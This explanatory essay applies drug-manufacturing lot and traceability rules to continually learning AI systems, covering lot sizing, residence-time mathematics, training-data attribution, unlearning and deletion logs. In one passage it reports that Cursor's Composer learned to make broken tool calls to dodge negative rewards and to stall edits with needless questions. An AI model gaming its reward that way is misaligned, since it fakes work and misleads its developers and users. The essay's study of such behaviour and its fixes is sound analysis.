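A manifest identifies one configuration, but a system that learns from use may pass through thousands in a day, too many to evaluate separately. The developer has to decide which configurations to group so that one test result, record or withdrawal can cover the whole group.

Drug makers group tablets into lots, or batches, for the same reason. In traditional manufacturing, workers fill a blender, run it and empty it, and whatever comes out is one lot. A continuous line may run for days or weeks, so the manufacturer has to choose where each lot ends.

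### Why a line that never stops needs lots

US drug regulations, published in the eCFR, impose several duties that only make sense for a bounded quantity. Under *§ 211.165 Testing and release for distribution*, a manufacturer must test each batch against its final specifications before releasing it. If a batch fails, *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires an investigation, even if the batch has already been distributed, and the investigation must cover other batches that may be connected with the failure. Related sections require the manufacturer to be able to trace each lot in case of a recall, and to keep a reserve sample large enough to repeat most of the tests twice.

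Suppose a production line has been running for three weeks when a pharmacist finds a tablet that is too strong. Without lots, the manufacturer would have no principled way to choose between recalling one bottle and recalling three weeks of production. Dividing production into lots lets it look up the number on the bottle, test the reserve sample, and recall that lot and any others found to have the same fault.

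If a cooking assistant starts recommending almonds to people with nut allergies, its developer has to make a similar choice. The developer needs to know which answers are suspect, which users to warn and which saved configuration to test. Keeping a reserve sample is easier for AI than for drugs, because a checkpoint doesn't deteriorate and testing doesn't use it up. The developer also has to save the rest of the manifest, or it may not be able to reproduce the behaviour.

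Release is harder because an assistant's answer reaches the user within seconds, while tablets can wait in a warehouse until the test results come back. The developer can test a configuration before it goes into service and then treat the answers it gives as the lot. If the system keeps learning while it works, some of those answers will come from configurations nobody has tested.

The drug regulations let manufacturers release some radioactive medicines before sterility tests are complete, because these medicines lose their strength so quickly. The manufacturer must still check identity and strength before release, and must finish the sterility tests as soon as possible. A developer could likewise run quick tests before it releases a checkpoint and slower ones while people are using it. A two-week evaluation of a checkpoint that lasts five hours would end far too late to protect its users,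 but the developer could still use the result to decide whom to warn and which later checkpoints to examine.

### The legal definition

For a drug made by a continuous process, eCFR's *§ 210.3 Definitions* describes a lot as "a specific identified amount produced in a unit of time or quantity". The manufacturer must also make it in a way that assures "uniform character and quality within specified limits". To call a stretch of production a lot, the manufacturer therefore needs grounds for believing that the tablets in it are alike, as well as a number to identify it.

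An investigator must be able to work out the complete history of a lot, from manufacture to distribution, from its lot number. An AI developer could meet a similar standard with a lot number linked to the manifests at the start and end of the lot, the data the system learned from in between, and the requests it answered during that period.

US rules for medical devices already apply the idea of a lot to software. Under eCFR's *Part 820—Quality Management System Regulation*, a lot may consist of devices with a single "software version", manufactured "under essentially the same conditions" and intended to be uniform within specified limits. That works for software that stays the same after release, but if a device learns from its patients, two copies with the same version number may soon behave differently.

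### How drug makers set the size

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies write common guidelines, adopted one on continuous manufacturing in November 2022. According to EMA's *ICH guideline Q13 on continuous manufacturing of drug substances and drug products* (2023), the European edition, a manufacturer can define the size of a batch by any of the following:

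- the quantity of output, such as 600 kg of tablets;
- the quantity of input, such as 600 kg of powder;
- the run time at a defined flow rate, such as ten hours at 60 kg an hour.

Manufacturers can use other methods if they justify them scientifically. They can also propose a range of batch sizes if they justify the range and explain how they will achieve it. In the guideline's example, a manufacturer makes tablets in batches of 360 to 1,080 kg, depending on demand, by varying how long the line runs. At 60 kg an hour, a batch would take 6 to 18 hours. The manufacturer also gives each predefined segment of a batch a code, so that staff can remove bad material without rejecting the whole batch.

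FDA's *Q13 Continuous Manufacturing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2023) contains the same rules, but only as recommendations, whereas the definition of a lot in the regulations is binding.

Whichever method the manufacturer uses, it should fix the intended size of each batch before production begins. Otherwise it could choose the boundaries to suit the results. Suppose a cooking assistant's specification allows wrong cooking times in at most 1% of recipes. The usual rate is 0.5%, but after a bad update it rises to 3% for four hours. If traffic is steady, a five-hour lot that includes those four hours has an error rate of 2.5% and fails. A developer that waited for the results could instead declare a 24-hour lot, which would have an error rate of about 0.9% and pass. It could also put the four bad hours into a separate small lot, discard that lot and report that nearly all its lots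 had passed.

A manufacturer that fixes the size of a lot can still remove faulty material during the run, under criteria it set in advance. The guideline recommends comparing the amount removed with the amount kept, which makes it harder to hide an unreliable process by throwing away much of its output.

### What industry disliked about the draft

In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2022) on the draft of Q13, EFPIA, the European drug industry's federation, wanted the main text to make clear that a lot can be a fraction of a production run. A line may run for several weeks, and manufacturers want to release and package the early tablets before it finishes. The final guideline refers to an older ICH definition that allows this, under which a batch "may correspond to a defined fraction of the production" (quoted in Manser and Bisschops, *Batch Definition and Traceability in Continuous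 Bioprocessing*, 2021). EFPIA also suggested that a batch could consist of several identical sub-cycles, so that a company could discard one after a technical failure and keep the rest.

Industry groups also objected to measuring lots by size at all. *Pharmaceutical groups want more clarity on continuous manufacturing guideline* (Eglovitch, 2021) reports that the US trade group BIO agreed that manufacturers need to define a batch, but pointed out that batch sizes can range widely because yields and flow rates vary. BioPhorum, an association of companies that make biological drugs, asked for more practical criteria, such as the working life of a virus filter.

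The engineering society ISPE objected to comparing discarded material with collected material. A careful manufacturer may discard extra tablets as a precaution, and the comparison would make its process look less reliable than a competitor's that took more chances. ISPE wanted the guideline to say that manufacturers "could" use this measure, but the final text still says they should consider it.

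Most of these objections apply even more strongly to AI. A chatbot may run for years without a planned stop, so its lots have to be fractions of a run. Its traffic can change several-fold between a weekday afternoon and a Sunday night. A developer that often withdraws doubtful updates may be safer than one that never does, so a high withdrawal rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reasons for the withdrawals.

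### The three rules for a learning system

Each of the ICH sizing rules has a fairly direct equivalent.

| Drug rule | Equivalent for AI | What it limits | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of output | Requests served | The number of answers that may need correcting | A large change learned from a few requests |
| Quantity of input | Tokens or pieces of feedback learned from | The amount of material that can change the system | A small amount of unusually harmful material |
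| Run time at a defined flow rate | Hours at a capped update rate | Time in service and the pace of updating | A small update with a large effect on behaviour |

The cap matters because time alone doesn't limit how much a system learns. A system might make ten small updates in a quiet hour and a thousand in a busy one. A developer could limit the number of training steps per hour or the distance the weights may move. Neither limit guarantees that behaviour will change slowly, but without one, a period of five hours is a poor guide to how much the system has learned.

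Cursor's five-hour loop gives the rules something concrete to work on.

**By requests served.** Suppose Composer handles a million requests in an average hour and Cursor sets the lot at five million. At that rate a lot would last five hours, but one that began on a busy afternoon might fill up in two and a half, before the next checkpoint was ready. The following lot would then start with the same checkpoint. On a quiet night a lot might take twenty hours. Cursor could train several checkpoints in that time, and would have to hold them back or accept a lot made by more than one model. This rule is most useful for limiting the size of a possible recall.

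**By amount of feedback.** Cursor could end each lot after, for example, five billion tokens from its users' sessions. A lot would take longer to fill at weekends, when traffic is low. Cursor can't simply generate more sessions because it prefers real users to simulated ones. People are much harder to simulate than computers, and a model of the user introduces errors of its own. The bigger difference from a drug production line is that users' reactions to one checkpoint become the training material for the next, so a fault in one lot can affect what the following lots learn.

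Cursor could divide training into lots by hours if it also capped the amount of training per hour, but it has not published such a cap. A five-hour lot is the easiest to schedule and explain. However, Daily Dose of DS, an online course, describes Cursor as releasing checkpoints "as often as every five hours", which suggests that five hours is the shortest interval, not a fixed one. Cursor could declare a range, as drug makers do, of 5 to 24 hours, and choose the intended length before each lot.

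For a system like Cursor's, the simplest lot is one checkpoint's period in service, with upper limits on both requests and hours. The weights stay the same throughout the lot, and the limits prevent a popular or long-lived checkpoint from producing more output than the developer could investigate. The developer can set these limits in advance and end the lot when either is reached.

### Boundaries forced by events

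A lot should also end early if the developer makes an important change to the system. Under the US definition, a batch comes from a single manufacturing order and the same cycle of manufacture, so a drug maker would not put tablets made from two recipes into one batch. A new base model is the clearest equivalent of a new recipe, because it replaces the tested weights. A new tool can matter just as much, because a coding agent that gains the ability to send emails can make mistakes that were previously impossible, even though its weights are the same.

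A new reward function is easier to overlook because it does not change the answers that the current weights produce. When a developer changes it, the manifest may be identical to the one from a minute earlier, even though the system will now develop in a different direction.

Cursor's Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, according to a daily.dev summary of the company's post. A developer that corrects the reward to stop such behavior is changing the manufacturing process, so it should start a new lot and record the reward function alongside the manifest.

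If every small edit ended a lot, the developer would again have one lot for each configuration. It could instead use coded segments, as the drug makers do, and decide in advance that a corrected typo starts a new segment, while a new tool, reward function or base model starts a new lot.

### How long a lot should be

Manser and Bisschops, in a paper for the equipment supplier Pall, write that a manufacturer using smaller batches loses less when it has to reject one but spends more on testing and quality control.

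A simple model shows how an AI developer might choose a length. Suppose the developer runs a full evaluation, costing C dollars, at the end of every lot of T hours. Testing then costs C/T dollars an hour. Harmful changes appear at an average rate of λ per hour, so a lot contains about λT of them. Each one is equally likely to appear at any point in the lot, which means that it goes undetected for T/2 hours on average, and it causes H dollars of harm per hour until the test finds it. The expected harm from one lot is therefore λT × H × T/2. Dividing this by T to get the harm per hour and adding the cost of testing gives

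cost per hour = C/T + λHT/2.

The first part falls as lots get longer, and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −C/T² + λH/2, equals zero:

T = √(2C/λH).

Suppose an evaluation costs $5,000, a harmful change appears about once every 1,000 hours (λ = 0.001), and each causes $10,000 of harm per hour. The best lot length is then √1,000, or about 32 hours.

| Lot length | Testing per hour | Expected harm per hour | Total per hour |
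|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $1,000 | $25 | $1,025 |
| 24 hours | $208 | $120 | $328 |
| 32 hours | $156 | $160 | $316 |
| 1 week | $30 | $840 | $870 |

These figures are invented, but they show that the developer doesn't need a very precise estimate, because a daily lot costs almost the same as the ideal one. If harmful changes were four times as common as the developer thought, the best length would halve, and keeping the old length would cost only 25% more than necessary. For a five-hour lot to be ideal, the evaluation would have to cost $125. A company like Cursor could run cheap automated tests on every checkpoint and a full evaluation after every sixth one, and λ would then include only the harmful changes that the cheap tests miss.

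Lot length should also depend on the number of users. If harm grows in proportion to use, a service with a hundred times as many users should have lots a tenth as long.

The formula assumes that:

- harmful changes appear at a steady rate and are rare enough that a lot seldom contains more than one;
- each causes harm at a constant rate that someone can express in money;
- the evaluation costs the same however long the lot is;
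- it finds every harmful change immediately, and the developer stops the harm at once.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If each evaluation has a 50% chance of catching a given problem, the average time before detection rises from T/2 to 3T/2, and the best lot length falls to about 18 hours. This calculation also assumes that a later evaluation may catch a problem that an earlier one missed. Running a fixed set of questions more often will not help if none of them tests for the problem.

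Slow evaluations are also expensive in this model. If results take two weeks and the system stays in service meanwhile, each harmful change lasts another 336 hours. With the same figures, that adds $3,360 an hour, more than ten times the total hourly cost of the ideal 32-hour lot. The delay doesn't change the best value of T, but a developer may gain more from speeding up its tests than from adjusting the length of its lots.

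The rate of problems may not be steady either. EMA warns drug makers that a long run can reveal faults that a short one does not, as equipment heats up, material accumulates or sensors get dirty. A learning system might similarly behave well for five hours but drift over five weeks, so a developer that wants longer lots needs evidence from runs at least that long. An hourly cost of harm makes little sense for a single disastrous answer, such as one that helps someone build a weapon, so the developer has to test for such answers before release, whatever lot length the formula recommends.

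### Lots for memory and retrieval

Documents, prompts and saved notes can change at any time, but a developer doesn't have to deploy each change immediately. It can collect the changes and release them together as a lot.

LinkedIn does this with the AI agent that answers its customers' support questions. Wang, Tu and colleagues explain in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) that the company avoids retraining the underlying model because its support information changes too fast. Instead, the system improves its prompt and its document searches.

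The documents come from help articles, learning content and product pages. Each time LinkedIn refreshes them, the software creates a dated snapshot and moves a pointer so that the agent searches only the newest one. The older snapshots stay in storage, so an investigator can find out what the agent could have read on a given date.

An evolutionary algorithm improves the prompts. A language model writes a group of candidates, and the software scores them on test questions and keeps the best. The next group comes from combining pairs of those prompts and making small changes. The business rules are fixed, and a prompt that breaks one scores zero or is removed. The model and the document snapshot also stay the same during each round, so a higher score reflects a better prompt.

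This process usually runs once a week, though a content refresh or a fall in quality can also trigger it. One cycle takes a few hours to several days. LinkedIn deploys a new prompt or search configuration only after it passes regression tests. It releases the change in stages and can return to the previous version. In this comparison, each weekly release begins a new lot, and a content refresh can start one early.

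The agent keeps context during a task but carries no hidden memory from one session to the next. Anything that lasts longer has to go through what Wang and colleagues call "explicitly versioned and evaluated artifacts", so a customer's conversation can permanently change the system only through a release.

LinkedIn compared the new system with its old agent, which had a handwritten prompt and a fixed search process, in a two-week trial with tens of thousands of users. The new system resolved 42.7% of product and technical questions without human help, compared with 33.7% for the old agent, and completed 66.6% of cancellations, compared with 61.9%. It also sent customers to the correct human team 68.8% of the time, compared with 38.2%, though this result came from only 356 decisions in each group. The trial tested the whole system, so it can't show whether versioning itself improved the answers.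 It does show that a company can hold changes for testing and still produce a considerably better product. Two weeks would normally cover only about two rounds of weekly changes, too few to reveal slow drift.

An assistant with personal memory can't hold every change until the next release, because a user who mentions a nut allergy today expects the assistant to remember it tomorrow. The developer can still put the software that writes and retrieves notes into the shared lot and test it with sample memories. Each user's notes then become a coded segment of that lot. If the developer finds a fault in the note-writing software, it can recall the whole lot, while a single wrong note affects only one user's segment.

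Personal memories could have their own limits, such as 50 new notes or 30 days, after which the software would run a short standard test with that user's notes loaded. Asking ten questions for each of a million users would mean ten million extra requests, so the developer would probably test only a sample. It would then learn something about memories in general but little about any particular user's.

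### Whether a lot of behaviour can be uniform

The discussion so far has assumed that the contents of an AI lot are alike. Drug makers have physical reasons to expect this of their own lots. In one of the ICH guideline's examples, a feeder delivers 20% too much of the active ingredient for 40 seconds. The blender mixes the surplus with the surrounding powder, so the concentration stays between 90% and 110% of the amount on the label and no tablets are spoiled. Tests on some tablets are therefore good evidence about others made at around the same time.

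An AI system has no comparable process that blends its answers. If one document in the recipe store is wrong about almond flour, users who ask about cakes get the full error rather than a diluted one, and users who ask about soup are unaffected.

Answers in the same lot can differ because the system changed during the lot, because it stores different memories for different users, or because users asked different questions. Freezing the checkpoint rules out only changes to the weights. Shorter lots also limit how much gradual change each lot contains, but even a one-second lot would contain answers to very different questions.

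Drug lots are not perfectly uniform either. In comments on the draft guideline recorded by EMA, the company Regeneron noted that small variations in the nutrients fed to cells could shift product quality within a single batch. The law requires uniformity only "within specified limits", and the manufacturer chooses the measurable properties, such as strength, to which those limits apply. An AI developer can also set limits on measurable properties, but it has to choose properties that reflect how the system can fail. An overall quality score is a poor choice. When Wang and colleagues tested their automated evaluator on 100 support chats, it agreed with human reviewers 87% of the time if it scored qualities such as relevance and support from the documents separately, but only 67% of the time if it gave just an overall score.

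A useful specification would therefore set separate limits for different tasks and groups of users. For example, it might require the assistant to leave out nuts for users with a saved nut allergy, not just give good recipes on average. The developer should also test the system at several points across the lot. EMA advises drug makers to average their measurements over suitable intervals instead of the whole run, because a long average can hide a short disturbance. Similarly, comparing only the first and last configurations could miss a problem that arose mid-lot and disappeared before the end.

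These measures only cover differences that the developer thought to look for, so a passing result is weaker evidence about the untested answers in an AI lot than about the untested tablets in a drug lot. Recall depends much less on whether the lot is uniform. Once someone discovers the mistake about almond flour, the developer can use its lot records to find everyone who asked for a cake recipe while that document was in the store, even if the lot passed every test.

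## Tracing what the system learned and where it ended up

If the cooking assistant learned from the faulty almond-flour document, the error can remain after the developer removes the document. Lot records alone will not be enough for a recall, because the developer also has to find the saved notes, training examples and later checkpoints that the document affected. This requires traceability, the ability to follow an input forward to the outputs it affected and an output back to its inputs.

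Drug makers face a similar problem with physical material. *Continuous Manufacturing of Small Molecule Solid Oral Dosage Forms* explains that faulty material spreads over a stretch of the run on a continuous line, whereas it stays in one place in a traditional batch. When one lot of powder follows another through a blender, the two mix, and some tablets contain both.

### How long powder stays in the line

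Engineers can't follow individual grains, so they measure how long material tends to stay inside the equipment. The residence time distribution, E(t), describes the spread of those times. E(t)dt is the fraction of the powder entering at one moment that leaves between t and t + dt later. The area under the curve is 1 because all the powder eventually leaves.

The engineer P. V. Danckwerts explained the idea in 1953 with an example quoted in *The distribution of "time of flight" in three dimensional stationary chaotic advection* (2014). The fluid entering a vessel suddenly switches from white to red, and F(t) is the red fraction of the fluid leaving at time t after the switch. F(t) rises from 0 to 1, and its slope is E(t).

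Engisch and Muzzio (2015), in *Using Residence Time Distributions (RTDs) to Address the Traceability of Raw Materials*, apply this to a tablet line at Rutgers University and describe two ways to measure the curve:

- **Pulse test:** engineers add a little tracer all at once and record its concentration at the outlet, C(t). Dividing C(t) by the area under it gives E(t).
- **Step test:** engineers switch the inlet from one steady concentration to another, as in the colour example. The outlet readings give F(t), and its slope gives E(t).

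The tracer has to flow like the powder it represents, without changing how the rest of the powder flows. EMA also suggests changing the amount of an existing ingredient, which avoids adding a foreign substance. Sánchez-Paternina, Martínez-Cartagena and Li (2022) imitated a switch between raw-material lots in *Residence time distribution as a traceability method for lot changes*. They used step changes with metformin and lactose, two powders with similar physical properties, and tracked them with near-infrared light.

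### The mathematics of a stirred tank

The simplest case is a tank that mixes its contents perfectly. Let V be its volume, q the flow rate and τ = V/q the average time that material stays inside. After a pulse of tracer, the outflow keeps removing a fixed share of whatever remains:

dC/dt = −C/τ, so C(t) = C₀e^(−t/τ).

The area under this curve is C₀τ. Dividing by it gives

E(t) = e^(−t/τ)/τ.

If τ is 60 seconds, half the pulse has left after 42 seconds and 99% after about 276 seconds. The curve never reaches zero, so the manufacturer has to decide how small a remainder it can ignore.

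To predict what happens when the input varies, engineers divide the incoming stream into short slices and treat each as a pulse. The concentration at the outlet is the sum of what arrives from all the earlier slices:

C_out(t) = ∫₀ᵗ C_in(t − s) E(s) ds.

This operation is a convolution. If contaminated powder enters the 60-second tank for 30 seconds, the contaminated share of the output peaks at 39%, then falls below 1% about 250 seconds after the contamination began.

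Engineers can also use the curve to trace a faulty tablet back to when the fault probably entered the line. For example, about 37% of the powder leaving the tank at any moment entered more than a minute earlier.

A real line has several vessels, and convolving their residence time curves gives one curve for the whole line. Hurley, Tantuccio and colleagues (2022) did this for a commercial product at Merck in *Development and Use of a Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Model Control Strategy*. They put 30 g or 100 g of the active ingredient into the blenders and measured its concentration downstream. They then changed the strength of the mixture in steps and compared the model's predictions with 54 tablet samples. The typical error was 1.4%, well within the 6% limit they had set in advance, and regulators accepted the model as part of the product's controls. In *Material Tracking in a Fully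 Continuous Drug Substance Process*, Luciani, Jeffery and colleagues used a residence time model on more complicated equipment at Eli Lilly, tracking material from 48 feed tanks through 12 processing steps.

Engisch and Muzzio show how to use the curve to set a lot boundary. In their example, a blender's output is 0.5% new material 30 seconds after a switch and 99.5% new material after 160 seconds. At 30 kg an hour, the mixed material produced between those times is about 1 kg, which the manufacturer can discard or release as a separate small lot. If the manufacturer instead puts the boundary somewhere within the mixed material, a recall of batch 3 may have to include batches 2 and 4.

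A blender's residence times also affect how well it dilutes a brief feeder fault. More mixing makes the error smaller but spreads it over more tablets. In a simulation by Engisch and Muzzio, a 1 g clump of active ingredient made some tablets too strong, but a blender with a wider spread of residence times diluted the clump enough to keep every tablet within limits. In *A flowsheet model for the development of a continuous process*, Garcia-Munoz, Butterbaugh and colleagues (2018) used a similar model to chart which feeder disturbances a tablet line can absorb.

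### Documents and notes can be followed directly

An AI system's retrieved documents and saved notes are easier to trace than powder, because the software can log which version of which document went into each answer. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) point out in *RADE* that people can then inspect the evidence behind an answer, track its versions and, in theory, check it. A document's residence time is the time from when it is added until it is deleted, and people can search the log to find every answer it went into.

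The log records which documents the model received, but not which ones it used. Zhang and colleagues report that models often make poor use of information in the middle of a long context. A recall based on the log would therefore warn some users unnecessarily, which is usually better than failing to warn someone who was affected. The developer can test whether the document caused a particular answer by asking the question several times with and without the document, if the rest of the configuration is still available.

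Copies are harder to trace. Suppose the cooking assistant reads the faulty document, tells a user with a nut allergy that almond flour is safe, and saves a note that this user can eat it. Deleting the document does not delete the note. The developer needs data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and what the system made from it. If every note links to the conversation and documents behind it, software can follow the error from the document to the notes and then to later answers.

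Summaries bring back some of the mixing. If the software condenses 14 notes into a paragraph, nobody can reliably remove one note's contribution from it. The developer can still delete the paragraph and write a new one from the other 13 notes, if it kept those notes.

| Where the information is | How to find affected answers | How to remove it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval store | Search the log for the document and version | Delete the document and update the search index | Notes and summaries based on it |
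| Saved memory | Search that user's log | Delete the note and rewrite any summaries | Training examples from past conversations |
| Current conversation | Read the session record | End the session | Anything the system saved from it |
| Weights | Estimate the influence, or suspect every later checkpoint | Retrain without the example | Later data that the model influenced |

### Training examples need not wash out

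Training repeatedly adjusts the same weights, so the effects of different examples blend together. An example's effect may remain in the weights indefinitely, whereas powder flowing through a tank must eventually leave.

A simple linear model shows the difference. Let dₙ be the distance between the current weights and those of the reference version, the fully evaluated configuration with which the developer compares later ones. Suppose each update adds a change, uₙ, and also pulls the weights 5% of the way back toward the reference:

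dₙ₊₁ = 0.95dₙ + uₙ.

After k more updates, the direct influence of one change is 0.95ᵏ of its original size. With an update every five hours, it fades as follows:

| Later updates | Time | Influence with the 5% pull | Influence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 95% | 100% |
| 14 | 3 days | 49% | 100% |
| 45 | 9 days | 10% | 100% |
| 90 | 19 days | 1% | 100% |

The pull acts like fresh powder flowing into the stirred tank, so an update's influence decays along the same kind of curve. Without the pull, the change stays at full size unless a later update happens to cancel it. Even with the pull, if each update begins a new lot, one bad update keeps more than 1% of its influence for nearly 90 lots, whereas a recall in the drug example might extend only to the neighbouring batches.

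The pull makes useful lessons fade as fast as harmful ones, so the system has to keep relearning the useful ones. The percentages also describe the weights, and behaviour may not change in proportion to them. A remaining 1% could still decide an answer if two options were almost equally likely. Real networks are not linear, and catastrophic forgetting can erase some old knowledge much sooner, but a developer can't rely on it to erase the harmful part.

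### When the model influences its own training data

The linear model leaves out an important effect, which is that a system's recommendations shape its later training data. Suppose some mistaken feedback makes the cooking assistant recommend almond flour slightly more often. More users try those recipes, many like them, and their approval becomes training data. By the time the effect of the original mistake has faded, the assistant has learned the same preference from newer examples. Those examples are all honest feedback from real users, so nothing in the log looks wrong.

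To include this, let each update contain some new information, xₙ, plus a small part, g, of the system's existing departure from the reference. The formula becomes

dₙ₊₁ = (0.95 + g)dₙ + xₙ.

| Feedback, g | What happens to one change |
|---|---|
| 0 | Falls to half after 14 updates and to 1% after 90 |
| 0.03 | Falls to half after 34 updates and to 1% after 228, or about 48 days |
| 0.05 | Never fades |
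| 0.06 | Doubles about every 70 updates, or 15 days |

A small amount of feedback can cancel the pull entirely. A tablet line would have a similar problem if some finished tablets went back into the hopper. The residence time method also requires a tracer that doesn't change the flow, but a training example can change which examples arrive later.

A developer could try to measure the feedback with a tracer of its own. It would make two copies of the system and train one to have a harmless trait, such as a preference for a particular spice. If both copies then learned from the same recorded conversations, the difference between them would show how quickly the direct influence of that training fades. If each copy instead learned from its own group of users, the difference would also include the feedback. The results would also depend on the tracer, because a model may retain a memorable invented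 fact for longer than a slight change in tone.

### Finding the examples behind an answer

An investigator may also need to trace a bad answer back to the training examples responsible for it. Training-data attribution estimates how an answer would change if the developer had trained the model without a particular example. The developer could measure this directly by retraining the model without each example in turn, but that would take far too much computation for a large model.

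Influence functions estimate the result from the finished model. For a training example z and an answer z′, the score is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

L is the loss, a measure of the model's error. Its gradient, ∇L, measures how the error changes as each weight changes. The formula compares the gradients for the example and the answer, and H, the Hessian, corrects for how sharply the training loss curves in different directions. For a language model, H is too large to invert, so every practical method approximates it.

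Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations by retraining. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a chosen grammatical pattern or fact. When only the full model had learned the pattern or fact, they checked whether each approximation ranked the removed sentences highly. To help the approximations, they scored each sentence on how much more it influenced the right answer than a wrong one.

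For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the pattern. For facts, the highest share was 35% on a general collection of texts and 26% on Wikipedia. In the results from one of the better methods on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France. Those sentences may have contributed to the answer, but they would not lead an investigator to a document that stated the fact wrongly.

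The model trained on the full Wikipedia text could pick the right answer from a list for about 660 of the 3,221 facts that appeared often enough to test. The researchers then removed the sentences linking the two halves of each of those facts, along with many that mentioned only one half, and retrained the model. The retrained model got only 261 of them wrong and still answered the rest correctly, perhaps by using related facts or guessing well. Much of what a model learns may therefore not be traceable to a short list of training examples.

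Larger models have not made the task easy. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which the 500 highest-ranked documents included ones supporting a fact in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Tracing a fact to its training documents can become harder when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 4 billion parameters, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could not have learned these facts elsewhere, so the researchers knew which documents were responsible. With one document per fact, an established method called TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of those documents. Adding irrelevant documents that resembled the test questions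 reduced its success to nearly zero.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to averaging across a document's tokens, only a few of which state the fact. The usual gradient also contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token. Once the model has learned the fact, p is close to 1, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to the score. Removing the factor and counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

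The correction also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy on the facts fell by 8% with TRAK's original scores and by 40% with the corrected scores, so the corrected scores identified far more of the documents that mattered. However, the invented-fact tests covered only single-token answers from models trained on one kind of task.

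Keyword search also did well on the invented facts, better than many of the gradient methods, so an investigator should probably search the training log for "almond flour" first. Keywords are much less useful if the model learned a habit from thousands of ratings that never mention it.

The influence formula assumes that training has minimized the loss, which is already doubtful for ordinary models and more so for one that updates every five hours. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also notes recent findings that influence scores may correspond only weakly to the effect of deleting the examples or giving them more weight. For now, a high score is a reason to investigate an example, but it doesn't prove that the example caused the answer.

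### Removing what the model learned

Even if the investigator finds the right examples, deleting them from the training data doesn't change the weights. The most dependable remedy is to retrain without them, but *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) says that a single training run for a large model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If the developer of a continually learning system has kept its checkpoints, a cheaper option is to return to the last one before the bad example and repeat the later updates without it. For an example discovered after 19 days, that means repeating about 90 updates. Those updates would still use feedback on answers from the affected model, so a thorough developer might have to discard that feedback as well.

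Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the existing weights until the model no longer shows the unwanted knowledge. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three common benchmarks:

- **TOFU** teaches a model questions and answers about invented authors, then tests whether an unlearning method can erase particular facts about them.
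- **MUSE** uses Harry Potter books and news articles to test whether the model still remembers either the exact words or their meaning.
- **WMDP** contains multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

Passing such tests is weak evidence that the knowledge has gone. According to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), a model may fail to state a fact when asked directly but state it when someone rephrases the question or asks the model to play a role. Tests can also miss damage to other knowledge. WMDP checks for this damage with a broad test of general knowledge, but few of the questions concern topics close to the hazardous ones. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* warns that a model could therefore lose much of its knowledge of safe microbiology while its overall score stays high.

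Further training is especially relevant to systems that keep learning in deployment. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a little more training can partly restore what a model seemed to have forgotten. Their benchmark tests six unlearning methods on three models. It includes attempts to recover the removed fact through such training, as well as questions that reach the fact through several steps of reasoning. According to *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, other researchers have brought knowledge back by training on related material.

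These experiments treat the extra training as an attack, but a continually learning system undergoes it routinely. A developer might remove a fact on Monday, pass every test that afternoon, and restore part of the fact by Friday through ordinary updates on related conversations. The developer would have to repeat the unlearning tests after later updates and keep some record of what it was testing for.

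The developer can make removal easier by storing the results of each customer's training in a separate file of weight adjustments. Deleting the file removes that customer's direct influence on the model, but it also removes everything useful in the file, and it doesn't remove knowledge that has already entered the shared weights.

### What the logs have to contain

To trace an error in both directions, the developer needs linked records of the following:

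- **Each answer:** its time and lot number, the manifest, and the identifier and version of every document and note in the context window.
- **Each document and note:** its source, its dates of addition and deletion, and links to whatever the system used to create it.
- **Each training update:** the starting checkpoint, the examples and their order, their rewards, the reward function and the random seed.
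- **Each training example:** the conversation it came from and the checkpoint that produced the answer.
- **Each deletion:** the item's identifier, the date, and the stores, summaries and updates that contained it.

It is easy to leave out which checkpoint produced each example, but without that record nobody can study how one version of the model influences the next. The training order and random seed matter because two runs on the same data can produce different models. Without them, a developer who removes an example and repeats the updates can't tell how much of the change in the model comes from the removal.

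Identifiers take up much less space than full conversations. At 400 million requests a day, the rate Cursor reported for Tab, one-kilobyte entries would add 400 gigabytes a day, or 36 terabytes over 90 days. If each entry also held 20 kilobytes of text, the total would be about 756 terabytes. The text also creates most of the privacy risk.

### When someone asks for deletion

Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant's developer to erase everything it holds about her. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, with exceptions such as data a company needs for a legal claim. The developer can delete her allergy note in seconds. But her conversations may be in the answer log, several training updates and a backup, and the developer needs the log to find them all.

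If the developer erases the log entries too, it can no longer show which checkpoints learned from her conversations or repeat those updates exactly, so part of the evidence may be missing if another user later has an allergic reaction. If the developer keeps the entries, it still holds information about her health after she asked it to stop.

Abbas and colleagues treat limits on retaining private data as a hard constraint, which a system may not violate however useful it is. On that view, better tracing can't justify an unlimited archive of conversations, and the developer has to trace errors with less personal information.

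A developer can store the text and the links separately. The log contains only random identifiers, while the text is kept in another database, encrypted with a different key for each user. When a user asks for deletion, the developer destroys that user's key, which makes the text unreadable. The log still shows that item 7319 was used in updates 41 to 43 and when the developer deleted it. An investigator could therefore identify the affected checkpoints but could no longer read the text they were trained on. Whether the remaining links count as personal data depends largely on whether anyone could connect them with the user.

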